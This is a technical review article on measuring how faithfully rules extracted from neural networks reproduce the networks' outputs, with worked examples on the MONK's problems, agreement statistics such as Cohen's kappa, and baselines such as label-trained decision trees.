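# Evaluating the fidelity of symbolic explanations of neural networks

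## What it means for extracted rules to match a network

A symbolic explanation of a neural network restates what the network does in a language that people can read and a computer can run, most often a list of if-then rules. Such explanations are useful because a network stores what it has learned in a large number of connection weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a diagnosis or a credit decision from those weights. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field from a routine Gallant published in 1988 that drew rules from a simple network. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) counted 132 extraction methods in their survey, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*. Each method produces a description of a network, and someone must then check whether that description is true.

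### The network and the rules as two functions

A trained classifier is a function N that takes an input x, such as a patient's measurements or the words of a news article, and returns a label N(x). An extracted rule set is a second function, R, that takes the same inputs and returns labels from the same list. Ciatto and colleagues' definition of extraction requires the extracted knowledge to work as a predictor itself, so that anyone can give both the same input and compare their outputs. A third function, h, gives the correct label, but we know its values only for labelled examples.

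Diederich's *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008) includes a rule set small enough to show in full. The rules come from a support vector machine, a different kind of model from a neural network but just as hard to interpret. The classifier decides whether a particular journalist wrote a business news article, based on numbers that reflect how often each word stem occurs.

```
IF interest ≤ 0 AND percent > 0.079 AND product ≤ 0.086          THEN target author
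IF us ≤ 0 AND price ≤ 0.027 AND compani ≤ 0.031 AND set > 0.061  THEN target author
IF market ≤ 0.075 AND number > 0.1                               THEN target author
IF percent ≤ 0.079 AND product ≤ 0.086 AND number ≤ 0.1
   AND set ≤ 0.061                                               THEN other author
IF us > 0 AND number ≤ 0.1                                       THEN other author
IF price > 0.027                                                 THEN other author
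IF market > 0.075                                                THEN other author
OTHERWISE                                                        other author
```

The extracted rule set has seven rules with 17 conditions in total, and it uses nine of the 200 available word stems. On the articles used to fit the rules, the rule learner's answer differed from the classifier's in 2.3% of cases.

The printed list of rules defines a function only when it comes with a convention for clashes and a default for inputs that no rule covers. For example, an article that scores 0.05 for "price", 0 for "market" and 0.2 for "number" satisfies one rule for the target author and another for somebody else. Two evaluators who apply different conventions to the same rules are testing different functions. In *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), every rule whose conditions hold adds its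 own weight to a label, and the label with the highest total is the output.

Conditions can also be richer than a threshold on one input. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe rules that apply when at least m of n conditions hold, rules that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, and fuzzy rules with terms like "high" and "low". Most methods in the survey by Ciatto and colleagues produce plain rule lists, but other forms are in use:

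- A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a label. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grew one by putting queries to the network.
- A logical formula is a single expression whose truth value gives the output, as in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026).
- An automaton is a finite set of states with a transition for each input symbol, and it suits recurrent networks, which process sequences.
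- A program is a set of instructions or clauses that a computer executes. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

### Three ways of extracting rules

Extraction that uses only a network's inputs and outputs is called *pedagogical*. Diederich's procedure, which is typical, trains the classifier on one part of the data, then runs it on the other part and records the labels it gives. A second learning algorithm then produces rules or trees from those inputs and labels. This second step does not use the correct labels, so the result is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier. The procedure works on any classifier, and nearly half of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues counted are pedagogical.

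*Decompositional* extraction derives rules from a network's individual units and their weights. For each hidden and output unit, the algorithm searches for combinations of incoming signals that are enough to switch the unit on, and writes each combination as a rule. It then combines these rules into ones that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so programmers use heuristics to limit the search. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), such methods typically scale only to very small networks.

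A mixed, or *eclectic*, method examines the units but writes rules that go straight from inputs to outputs.

Extracting rules from a network's weights does not guarantee that the rules are true of the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that decompositional methods assume each unit takes discrete values after training. Many units do so only roughly, and an error in one layer's rules passes into the next. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* goes further and attributes an irreducible fidelity gap to the older methods, which approximate a network after training. It claims that its own networks avoid the gap because a network is identical to its formula when every neuron meets a stated condition. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, and a long enough rule list reproduces its answer on all of them, though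 the list would be too long to be a readable explanation.

### The four criteria, and one that is missing

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the criteria that became standard in the field:

- **Fidelity**: the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same label.
- **Accuracy**: the share of test inputs on which the rules give the correct label.
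- **Consistency**: whether rules extracted after separate training runs classify new inputs alike.
- **Comprehensibility**: in practice a count of the rules and of the conditions in each.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the third term, consistency, for a different property. It calls a rule set consistent if at least one network could satisfy every rule in it.

None of the four assesses plausibility, which is how convincing the rules look. Plausibility depends on the reader, whereas fidelity depends on the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in noting that an explanation can be convincing without being true of the model, or true of the model without being convincing. Diederich's authorship rules have high fidelity, at least on the articles used to fit them, but little plausibility, because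 few editors would name the stems "set" and "number" as the marks of a particular journalist.

The opposite case, a plausible rule that doesn't match the network, does more harm because nothing prompts the reader to check it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), on the explanations language models write for their own answers, cites studies in which people often found the explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong. Readers can make a similar mistake with extracted rules. A doctor who approves a rule because it is good medicine has learned something about the rules, h, but nothing about the network, N. A crude check is to randomize the network's weights and extract again. If the same explanation comes out, it didn't depend on what the network had learned.

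### Zhou's dilemma

For a network that makes no mistakes, the fidelity and the accuracy of the rules are the same number. Zhou's argument concerns networks that do make mistakes. Take an input t that the network gets wrong, so that N(t) ≠ h(t). If the rules give the network's label, they gain fidelity and lose accuracy. If they give the correct label, they gain accuracy and lose fidelity. An input that the network gets right can count towards both scores, and an input that it gets wrong can count towards one at most. Zhou does not put this as an inequality, but his argument yields one when summed over a test set:

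fidelity of R + accuracy of R ≤ 1 + accuracy of N

With a network that is 90% accurate, rules of perfect fidelity are exactly 90% accurate, and perfectly accurate rules have a fidelity of 90%.

Zhou had met the problem with an algorithm that he and colleagues had published a year earlier. Its rules had high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another, and the four criteria gave no way to choose between them. Zhou proposed choosing according to what the rules are for. People who want an accurate classifier that they can read extract rules *using* a network. Copying the network's mistakes doesn't help them, so Zhou would drop fidelity from their criteria. Others want to understand a particular network, and extract rules *for* it. Its mistakes are part of what they need explained, so Zhou would drop accuracy instead. Rules that are more accurate than the network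 are even unwelcome in this case, because they cannot show how it works.

NeuroRule, published 22 years after this advice, is a good test of it. Kodavanti and colleagues trained small networks on three medical datasets, then used a genetic algorithm to evolve rule sets, rewarding agreement with the network's outputs. That objective makes the method a form of rule extraction from a network. However, they report accuracies and condition counts, but not how often the rules agree with the network on the test data.

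When fidelity is not reported, it can be partly inferred from the accuracies of the network and the rules. In one experiment on breast cancer data, the network was trained on cases from the middle 80% of the distribution, and cases with extreme values were set aside. On held-out middle cases, the network was always right and the rules were right 94.7% of the time, so their fidelity was also 94.7%. On the extreme cases, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%, so the two must have given different labels on at least 15% of those cases.

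Kodavanti and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that the rules capture general principles. That score is good news for anyone who wants a good classifier, but it would mislead a hospital that runs the network and reads the rules to find out what the network does. The network misclassifies about one extreme case in four and the rules about one in eleven, and a reader of the rules would have no way to tell that the network makes more errors. When the researchers also rewarded brevity, the average rule set shrank from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, which presumably makes it more persuasive, but the minimum disagreement between the rules and the network on extreme cases rose to 16.6%.

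So the distinction between the two purposes holds up well. Dropping a criterion outright is harder to defend.

Fidelity is still useful as a training signal for people who only want a good classifier. Kodavanti and colleagues used the same method to evolve rules from the network's labels and from the original labels. The rules evolved from the network's labels were more accurate in 15 of the 18 comparisons, though some of the margins were tiny.

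Accuracy is worth measuring even when the aim is to understand the network, because it can expose a mismatch. If the rules and the network differ in accuracy by 15 points, they disagree on at least 15% of inputs. Similar accuracies don't establish high fidelity, although *xDNN(ASP)* treats them as a sign of it, with networks above 95% and the best rules at 94%. If a network is wrong on 5% of cases and its rules are wrong on a different 6%, the two disagree on 11%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 89% to 99% depending on how much the errors overlap. In practice, rule sets of equal accuracy do differ in fidelity. The rules in *Bern2Edge* (2026) match the accuracy of an earlier method, ECLAIRE, at 84.4%, but have higher fidelity, at 91.8%.

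Zhou keeps consistency on both lists, but he seems to have missed that his own argument counts against it when the aim is to understand a network. If two training runs produce networks that disagree about an input, rules that are faithful to each network must also disagree, so they score lower on consistency.

The dilemma does not account for every low score. The network made no errors on the middle cases of the breast cancer data, so accuracy and fidelity did not conflict there, yet the rules still lost 5.3 points on both measures. *CORTEX* (2025) follows the older practice of requiring a single rule set both to classify any sample appropriately and to be faithful to the underlying model.

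### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that rules "match" a network may mean that the rules predict its outputs, generated its training data, or describe its internal computation. These are different claims. Suppose an experimenter labels patients positive exactly when they have a fever and, by accident, every patient with a fever also has a cough, and nobody else does. A network trained on this data learns to respond only to the cough. One extraction method returns "IF fever THEN positive" and another returns "IF cough THEN positive".

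Both rules predict the network's outputs perfectly on this dataset. Comparing R with N supports a claim about outputs only for the inputs compared. A single patient with a cough and no fever would be enough to distinguish the two rules, because they predict different outputs for that patient.

Only the fever rule generated the data. To test such a claim, an evaluator needs planted rules, which the experimenter used to produce the labels and therefore knows. The evaluator then compares the extracted rules with the planted ones rather than with the network. In its online catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, says such tests assume that a model that predicts accurately relies on the intended rationale. In the same entry, it warns that models may instead learn spurious correlations or find valid rationales that people did not think of.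 The assumption fails in the fever example, so the test would penalize a method for returning the cough rule even though that rule correctly describes the network.

The cough rule also describes what happens inside this network, but comparing outputs could not establish that, even across every possible input. The rules "exactly one of the two switches is on" and "at least one switch is on, and not both" give the same answer in all four cases, yet they suggest different intermediate steps, and a network could be built either way. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a similar point about the reasoning text that language models produce before an answer, which can present a valid path to the solution without reflecting the process that led to the output. Writers on language models usually call an explanation faithful if it does reflect that process. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language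 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness by the model's underlying reasoning process, so matching outputs is not enough. Evidence for faithfulness has to come from inside the network, for instance by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the rules predict.

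## Measuring how often the rules and the network agree

Of these three claims, the one about outputs is the easiest to test. An evaluator runs the rules R and the network N on the same n inputs and counts the matches:

fidelity = (number of inputs where R(x) = N(x)) / n

The result estimates the probability that R and N give the same answer to an input drawn from a stated distribution. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text, defines fidelity as that probability and estimates it on texts not used to fit the rules. A high value can mean that the rules describe the network, but it can also mean only that one answer is very common, or that the rules and the network are both good at the same task.

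### The MONK's problems

In a small example, we can count every input instead of sampling. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) compared nearly twenty learning algorithms on three tasks in *The MONK's Problems*. The inputs are imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape and body shape (each round, square or octagonal), smiling (yes or no), object held (sword, balloon or flag), jacket colour (red, yellow, green or blue) and tie (yes or no). That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 possible robots.

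- In MONK-1, a robot is positive if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The training set has 124 robots.
- In MONK-2, a robot is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have the first value listed above. The training set has 169 robots.
- In MONK-3, a robot is positive if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. The training set has 122 robots, and about 5% of them carry the wrong label.

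Each test set contains all 432 robots. The UCI Machine Learning Repository still distributes the data as *MONK's Problems* (1992). It codes the attributes as a1 to a6, so a red jacket is a5 = 1.

We can realistically assume a network that computes the MONK-1 rule exactly, because Thrun's network classified all 432 robots correctly. Heads and bodies match on 144 robots, 108 have red jackets, and 36 have both properties, so the network classifies 144 + 108 − 36 = 216 robots as positive, exactly half.

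We can compare two incomplete explanations of this network, each containing half of the rule, with an empty rule list that always outputs "negative".

| Measure | Red means positive, all else negative | Equal shapes mean positive, all else negative | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in agreement | 324 of 432 | 360 of 432 | 216 of 432 |
| Fidelity | 75% | 83.3% | 50% |
| Fidelity where the network answers positive | 50% | 66.7% | 0% |
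| Fidelity where the network answers negative | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Coverage | 25% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Fidelity on covered inputs | 100% | 100% | none covered |

### Fidelity by class and by rule

The red-jacket explanation misses 108 robots, all of them positives. The overall score of 75% doesn't show this, but per-class fidelity does. For a class c, it is the share of the inputs the network labels c that the rules also label c. Per-class fidelity matters most when the important class is rare. If a network flags 20 patients in 1,000 and the rules flag nobody, overall fidelity is 98%, but fidelity on the flagged class is zero. However, per-class figures don't show how common each class is.

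An evaluator can also measure agreement separately for each answer the rules give, which is often what a reader of the rules needs. The network always agrees when the red-jacket explanation gives "positive", but agrees on 216 of 324 robots (two thirds) when it gives "negative".

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, estimated fidelity for each rule separately. They grew decision trees from the outputs of neural networks and gave each leaf an interval for the probability that the network would assign the same label. In a tree for a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, one short rule about solubility had an interval of 0.961 to 1.0. Another leaf had an interval of 0.451 to 0.656, so a reader should infer almost nothing about the network from it. The paper estimated these intervals from data not used to grow the trees. When fidelity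 was estimated from the training data instead, the estimates were too high by six percentage points on average across 25 datasets.

### Correcting for common answers

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated classifiers would reach by giving each answer as often as R and N do:

κ = (F − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here F is the fidelity, and pₑ is found by multiplying the network's rate of predicting each class by the rules' rate for that class, then adding the products. For the red-jacket explanation, the network predicts positive half the time and the rules do so a quarter of the time, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

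Correcting for chance agreement matters more on an unbalanced task. Only 142 of the 432 robots in MONK-2 are positive, so an empty rule list that always answers "negative" has 67.1% fidelity to a perfect network, but a kappa of zero. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports a real case in which two automatic classifiers judged the written reasoning of language models. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases and 70.7% of another, yet kappa was almost the same for both, at 0.35 and 0.36.

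*Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) records the criticism that kappa depends on how the classes are balanced. If the rules flag 10 of the 20 patients above and nobody else, fidelity is 99% and kappa is 0.66, whereas 99% fidelity on evenly split classes gives a kappa of 0.98. Kappa values from two datasets are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between the two directions of disagreement, so it needs to be reported with the per-class figures.

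### Coverage and the default class

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. The red-jacket rule covers 108 robots, or 25%, and matches the network's output on all of them. The other 324 robots get the default answer, which matches on 216. So two-thirds of this explanation's agreement with the network comes from the default answer, which contains no information about jackets or shapes.

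The treatment of uncovered inputs can decide the result. The single rule "red means positive" has a fidelity of:

- 25% if an input without a rule counts as a disagreement;
- 50% if the default is "positive";
- 75% if the default is "negative";
- 100% if the evaluator scores covered inputs only.

All four calculations are legitimate, so a percentage isn't usable unless the paper states which convention it follows. A paper can remove the ambiguity by reporting coverage, fidelity on covered inputs, and overall fidelity with the default.

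High coverage doesn't make a rule correct, since a rule can apply to every input and be wrong about most of them. When the rules are the paths of a decision tree, total coverage is always 100% because every input reaches a leaf. Counting how few rules cover most of the inputs is then more useful. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extracted rules from a network that sorts scientific papers by topic using their words and citations. Their ten broadest rules covered 79.8% of the papers in one collection, compared with 34.6% for an earlier method.

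### Comparing scores instead of labels

Many networks compute a score, such as a probability of 0.51, and turn it into a label by applying a threshold. Label fidelity ignores the score and compares only the labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the network gives every input 0.51 while the rules give 0.99. Fidelity is 100% because every label is positive, even though 0.51 is barely above the threshold and 0.99 is close to certainty. If the rules gave every input 0.49 instead, fidelity would be zero, although the scores would differ by only 0.02. The average difference in scores would rank the second case as the closer match. It makes sense to report both measures, and to lead with the one that compares the output people act on.

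When the output is a number with no threshold, exact matches are rare, so agreement has to be measured by how close the predictions are. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear model to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The linear model's predictions were close to the network's, with a score of 0.9186, but it underperformed at predicting the real costs.

### Accurate models agree anyway

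None of these variants deals with the largest problem. Let the network have accuracy a and the rules accuracy b on the same test inputs. Wherever both are right, they agree. The network is wrong on a share 1 − a and the rules on a share 1 − b, so at least one of them is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. They must therefore agree on the rest:

fidelity ≥ 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

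Two models that are each 96% accurate agree on at least 92% of inputs, regardless of the number of classes and even if the models were developed independently.

If a network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 test inputs and the rules misclassify a different 40, the two disagree on 80 inputs and agree on the other 920, so fidelity is 92%. However, the rules give the correct label on all 40 inputs that the network gets wrong. Someone who read the rules to find out where the network fails would find none of its actual errors, and would also expect errors on 40 inputs that it classifies correctly.

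Kappa does not reveal this. If the two classes and the errors are evenly split, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84, which looks like strong agreement.

The MONK-3 results include a real pair of this kind. Thrun trained a network that made 12 errors on the 432 robots, an accuracy of 97.2%. A different team used the decision-tree algorithm ID3 and made 24 errors, an accuracy of 94.4%. The tree was learned from the labels, without using the network, yet the two can disagree on at most 36 robots. The tree's fidelity to the network is therefore at least 91.7%, which would look respectable if the tree were presented as an extracted explanation.

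Researchers who compare vision models with people have the same difficulty, because raw overlap in errors "mostly restates accuracy" (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026). They use error consistency, which applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the answers themselves. On a two-class task, two models with 96% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of inputs. The pair in the example agreed on 92%, so their error consistency is −0.04, close to the 0 expected by chance.

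Error consistency has limits as a measure of fidelity. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that it is undefined when both models are perfect, and zero when exactly one is, whatever the accuracy of the other. Both MONK-1 explanations would therefore score zero against the perfect network, although one is clearly better. Two models with very different accuracies cannot score high either. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) acknowledges that the measure corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

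### Two checks: a label-trained tree and the network's errors

A more direct approach is to fit a second tree to the true labels instead of the network's predictions, using the same algorithm, training inputs and size limit. The evaluator then measures how often each tree agrees with the network on the test set. The label-trained tree contains no information about the network beyond what the task itself implies, so its fidelity shows how much agreement to expect without extraction. If the extracted tree scores 92% and the label-trained tree 91%, extraction has added one percentage point of fidelity.

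The second check is fidelity on the network's errors, which is the share of inputs with N(x) ≠ h(x) on which R(x) = N(x). Zhou's dilemma applies to these inputs, where rules that give the correct answer disagree with the network. There are few such inputs, so they have little effect on overall fidelity, at most four percentage points for a network that is 96% accurate.

Lal and Mithal (2022) ran both checks in *NN2Rules*. Their method derives rules from the weights of a small network. The full rule list reproduces the network's label on every input by construction, but it can be very long, so they also tested a pruned list containing only the rules that at least one training example satisfied. They compared it with two trees, one trained on the true labels and one on the network's labels. In each cell below, the first figure is fidelity on all test inputs and the second is fidelity on the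 network's errors.

| Dataset | Tree from true labels | Tree from network's labels | Pruned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.1% / 83.4% | 94.9% / 85.5% | 99.2% / 98.2% |
| Contraception | 82.0% / 79.8% | 93.6% / 90.4% | 95.9% / 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.5% / 53.1% |
| Cars | 93.1% / 46.2% | 95.1% / 38.5% | 94.5% / 53.8% |

On the contraception data, learning from the network's labels raises the tree's score by more than ten points on both measures, so that tree has clearly picked up something specific to the network. On the income data, it adds about one point overall and two on the errors. Reporting only the 94.9% would hide the fact that a tree can reach 94.1% without using the network at all.

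The two nursery trees have identical scores, probably because they are the same tree or nearly so. If a network labels its training examples correctly, a surrogate trained on the network's labels gets the same labels as a tree trained on the dataset. Telling the two trees apart requires inputs that the network mislabels, or new inputs outside the training data.

The nursery row also shows that similar overall agreement can hide a large difference on the network's errors. The pruned rules and the trees are within 0.1 points of each other on the whole test set, but the trees match the network on 87.5% of its errors and the pruned rules on 53.1%. Lal and Mithal argue that surrogates fitted to training data are poorly suited to explaining test errors, because those errors often come from patterns that the training data represent poorly. But their pruned rules, which did worse than the trees on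 these errors, also depend on the training data.

The number of errors can be very small, though. The percentages for the cars data are consistent with a test set with 13 network errors, of which the three explanations reproduced six, five and seven. The surrogate appears worse than the label-trained tree because of a single car. Evaluators should report the number of errors beside the percentage.

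The second check, like the first, needs the label-trained tree as a baseline. The tree reproduced 87.5% of the network's nursery errors without access to the network, presumably because models trained on the same examples make some of the same mistakes. A high score on errors is therefore evidence of a link with the network only to the extent that it exceeds the tree's score.

Rules with 92% fidelity that do poorly on these checks still predict the network's answer 92% of the time on inputs like the test inputs, however well a rival tree does. But they give no reason to believe that the extraction found anything about this network that the task alone would not have suggested.

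### What papers report

For two-class tasks, readers can often recover the missing figure themselves. Two wrong answers are then the same answer, so fidelity equals a + b − 1 plus twice the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Rearranging gives

fidelity on the network's errors = (F + 1 − a − b) / (2(1 − a))

With the rounded figures for the cars data, this gives 46% for the label-trained tree and 38% for the surrogate, as Lal and Mithal reported.

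Johansson and colleagues published accuracy and fidelity for all 25 of their datasets, but did not include a tree trained on the labels or separate figures for the network's errors. On tic-tac-toe positions, their network was 98.1% accurate and the extracted tree 91.3%, so fidelity had to be at least 89.4%. The reported fidelity was 91.2%, and the formula implies that the tree repeated about half of the network's errors. On German credit data, both models were about 65% accurate and fidelity was only 82.3%, but the tree repeated about 75% of the network's errors. The German credit result is better evidence of a link between the tree and the network, despite the lower fidelity, because the two accuracies alone guarantee less than 30% agreement.

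Of recent papers, the one by Gao and colleagues comes closest to the full protocol. Its rules use up to 16 yes-or-no variables read from a language model's hidden states. The rules agreed with the model on 88.8% of test inputs on average over six two-class tasks, where always giving the more common answer would have scored between 50.0% and 57.2%. On the 281 test inputs that the model got wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for similar rules based on the words in the text.

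The researchers then refitted the rules' weights to the true labels. Fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the rules still matched 63.7% of the model's errors, a difference of about seven inputs. So it mattered very little whether the weights were fitted to the model's answers or to the correct ones. The refitted rules are still not a clean label-trained baseline, because they kept variables that the researchers had taken from inside the model and selected using its predictions. Those variables may well explain why the rules and the model agree, and a baseline whose variables were chosen without the model would help to show how much of the agreement they explain.

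Other papers report accuracies that only put bounds on the fidelity of a tree trained on the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026) explains a boosted-tree classifier, which is not a neural network but poses the same problem, with a surrogate tree of depth three whose fidelity on held-out data is 92.1%. It also describes a separate tree trained on the true labels, with an accuracy of 80.2% against the classifier's 85.1%, but does not report that tree's fidelity. Given these accuracies, the separate tree's fidelity could be anywhere from 65.3% to 95.1%, so the surrogate's could be up to 26.8 points higher or up to 3 points lower.

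The same arithmetic is more favorable to *xDNN(ASP)*, which inferred high fidelity from accuracy alone. With the network at 96.3% accuracy and the rules at 94%, fidelity must be at least 90.3%. A baseline decision tree was 84.4% accurate, so it can agree with the network on at most 88.1% of inputs. If both sets of figures hold for the same test inputs, the rules have higher fidelity than the baseline, though they could still reproduce none of the network's errors.

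Cavalcante and Rocha compared their rules only with those from another extraction method. On one collection of papers, they raised fidelity from 78.6% to 90.7%, a real improvement over the other extractor. The network's accuracy there was 74.4%, so a comparison with a tree trained on the labels would have been informative. On two of their four datasets, the network was 99.9% or 100% accurate, so fidelity there is practically the same as accuracy.

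The bounds can also reveal inconsistent figures. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (Wang, Wang and Tang, 2020) reports accuracy and fidelity for its method and for several decision trees. On data about pregnancy risk, the network was 99.39% accurate and one of the trees 96.59%. Those accuracies are 2.8 points apart, so the tree's fidelity cannot exceed 97.2%, but the table gives 98.50%. Wang and colleagues did not specify which labels they used to train the tree. The accuracy may come from a tree trained on the true labels and the fidelity from another trained on the network's labels. If so, they already had the first tree as a baseline and could have completed the comparison by measuring how often it agreed with the network.

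## Choosing the inputs for the comparison

Fidelity depends on the inputs used for the comparison, so it can change even when the network and the rules stay the same. On MONK-1, the red-jacket explanation agreed with the network on 75% of the 432 robots, a quarter of which wear red. If 90% wore red and nothing else changed, its fidelity would be 96.7%. If the comparison used only robots with matching head and body shapes and jackets of other colours, its fidelity would be zero.

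Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, reports a mild case of this. His decision tree for a network that controls elevators agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions when all the traffic was going down, and on 91.9% when there was also heavy traffic going up. Other changes of input have much larger effects, so a fidelity claim should always name its distribution. The usual choices support different claims:

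| Inputs | What high fidelity supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The rules predict the network on more cases like those collected | Rare cases and new combinations are missing |
| Every possible input | The rules predict the network everywhere | Feasible only for small input spaces |
| Uniform random inputs | The rules predict the network on most possible inputs | Most of these inputs may never occur |
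| Samples from a fitted generator | The rules predict the network on realistic new cases | The generator may not be realistic |
| Shifted data | The rules still predict the network after this particular change | Another change may give another result |
| Inputs near one case | The rules account for one decision | The result doesn't extend to other cases |

In the earlier example, the fever rule and the cough rule both have perfect fidelity on held-out patients, although the network responds only to the cough. Suppose that 30% of patients have both symptoms, the rest have neither, and a generator draws each symptom independently at that rate. Exactly one symptom will appear in 42% of the generated patients, so the fever rule's fidelity falls to 58% while the cough rule's stays at 100%. This difference between the rules is real, but it shows up only on patients unlike any in the data. Whether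 it matters in practice depends on whether such patients could turn up.

Full enumeration avoids the choice of distribution. An evaluator who has listed every input on which the explanation and the network disagree can calculate fidelity under any distribution by subtracting the total probability of those inputs from 1. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion combinations, which a small network can process. A stretch of DNA with 57 positions has 4⁵⁷ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁴, which is too many to run, so covering them all would require a proof. Uniform sampling estimates the fidelity that enumeration would give if every input were equally likely. Craven considers it reasonable when the goal is a description with equally high fidelity across the whole input space.

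Inputs near one case can make a poor global explanation look perfect. For a robot with a round head, a square body and a red jacket, changing one attribute at a time gives 11 neighbours, and the red-jacket explanation matches the network on all of them. *ReasonX* fits its local surrogates to randomly generated neighbours and treats the resulting explanations as valid only for the specific instance. Even that claim depends on which neighbours are sampled. Kodavanti and colleagues point out that LIME, a popular local method, can give different explanations of the same input after small changes in the sampling.

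### TREPAN: asking the network for more labels

Ordinary decision-tree algorithms run short of data as they go, because each split divides the training examples into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik saw that this shortage is unnecessary in rule extraction, since a trained network can label any input. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. The network labels the training examples, and its answers replace the correct labels.
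2. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each round, TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those inputs.
3. TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 inputs for the chosen leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, it generates more, drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. Generated inputs must satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf.
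4. It finds the single condition that best separates the network's labels, then tries to improve it by building an m-of-n test around it.
5. For each new branch, it queries the network until it is 95% confident that at least 95% of inputs there get the same label. If it reaches that confidence, the branch stays a leaf. Otherwise, the branch becomes a candidate for expansion.
6. It stops when no candidates remain or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

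Craven and Shavlik grew their trees partly on generated inputs but measured fidelity on held-out real ones. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on DNA sequences to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On heart disease data, it was 94.1%. The network was 84.5% accurate on that data and the better of two trees trained on the true labels was 74.6% accurate, so that tree could have agreed with the network on at most 90.1% of cases. Extraction therefore improved fidelity by at least four points over training on the true labels. The DNA result is weaker because the extracted tree matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network's output, and the two-class formula implies that it repeated only about 40% of the network's errors.

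In his thesis, Craven changed the source of the inputs and measured the effect on fidelity in six classification tasks. With uniform sampling, fidelity was considerably lower on three of the tasks. With no generated inputs, it was also lower on three, but on a telephone dataset it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that dataset depend on one another, so drawing them separately had produced misleading combinations.

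All of these scores come from held-out real data, which puts uniform sampling at a disadvantage. A tree fitted to uniform samples might well do better on uniformly sampled test inputs.

### Rules evolved from real and random inputs

Kodavanti and colleagues tested both shifted data and random inputs in their NeuroRule experiments. They used data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and treated the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each dataset as the training distribution, setting aside the extreme cases. This gave nine tests, including the breast cancer test described earlier. Each run evolved a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations, and the results are averages over ten runs.

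In another experiment, they treated the original data as no longer available. They generated as many random inputs as the dataset had cases, drawing each feature's value between its minimum and maximum. They then used the network to label these inputs and evolved rules to match the labels.

As before, the published accuracies put limits on fidelity, provided that the networks and rules faced the same test cases. These are the limits for breast cancer:

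| Share of data treated as middle | Rules from real inputs: middle cases | Rules from real inputs: extreme cases | Rules from random inputs: middle cases | Rules from random inputs: extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.7% | 66.8–85.0% | 92.7% | 62.6–89.2% |
| 90% | 91.7–95.9% | 82.5–94.9% | 86.2–90.4% | 79.5–97.9% |
| 95% | 82.4–97.4% | 92.0–94.6% | 74.9–89.9% | 87.4–90.0% |

For rules evolved from real inputs, fidelity was certainly lower on extreme cases at the 80% split. At the other two splits, and at all three for heart disease and diabetes, the ranges overlap, so fidelity may have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Extreme cases can also be easier to classify. At the 95% split, the breast cancer network was 98.7% accurate on extreme cases and 92.5% on middle ones, perhaps because extreme measurements often make the diagnosis obvious.

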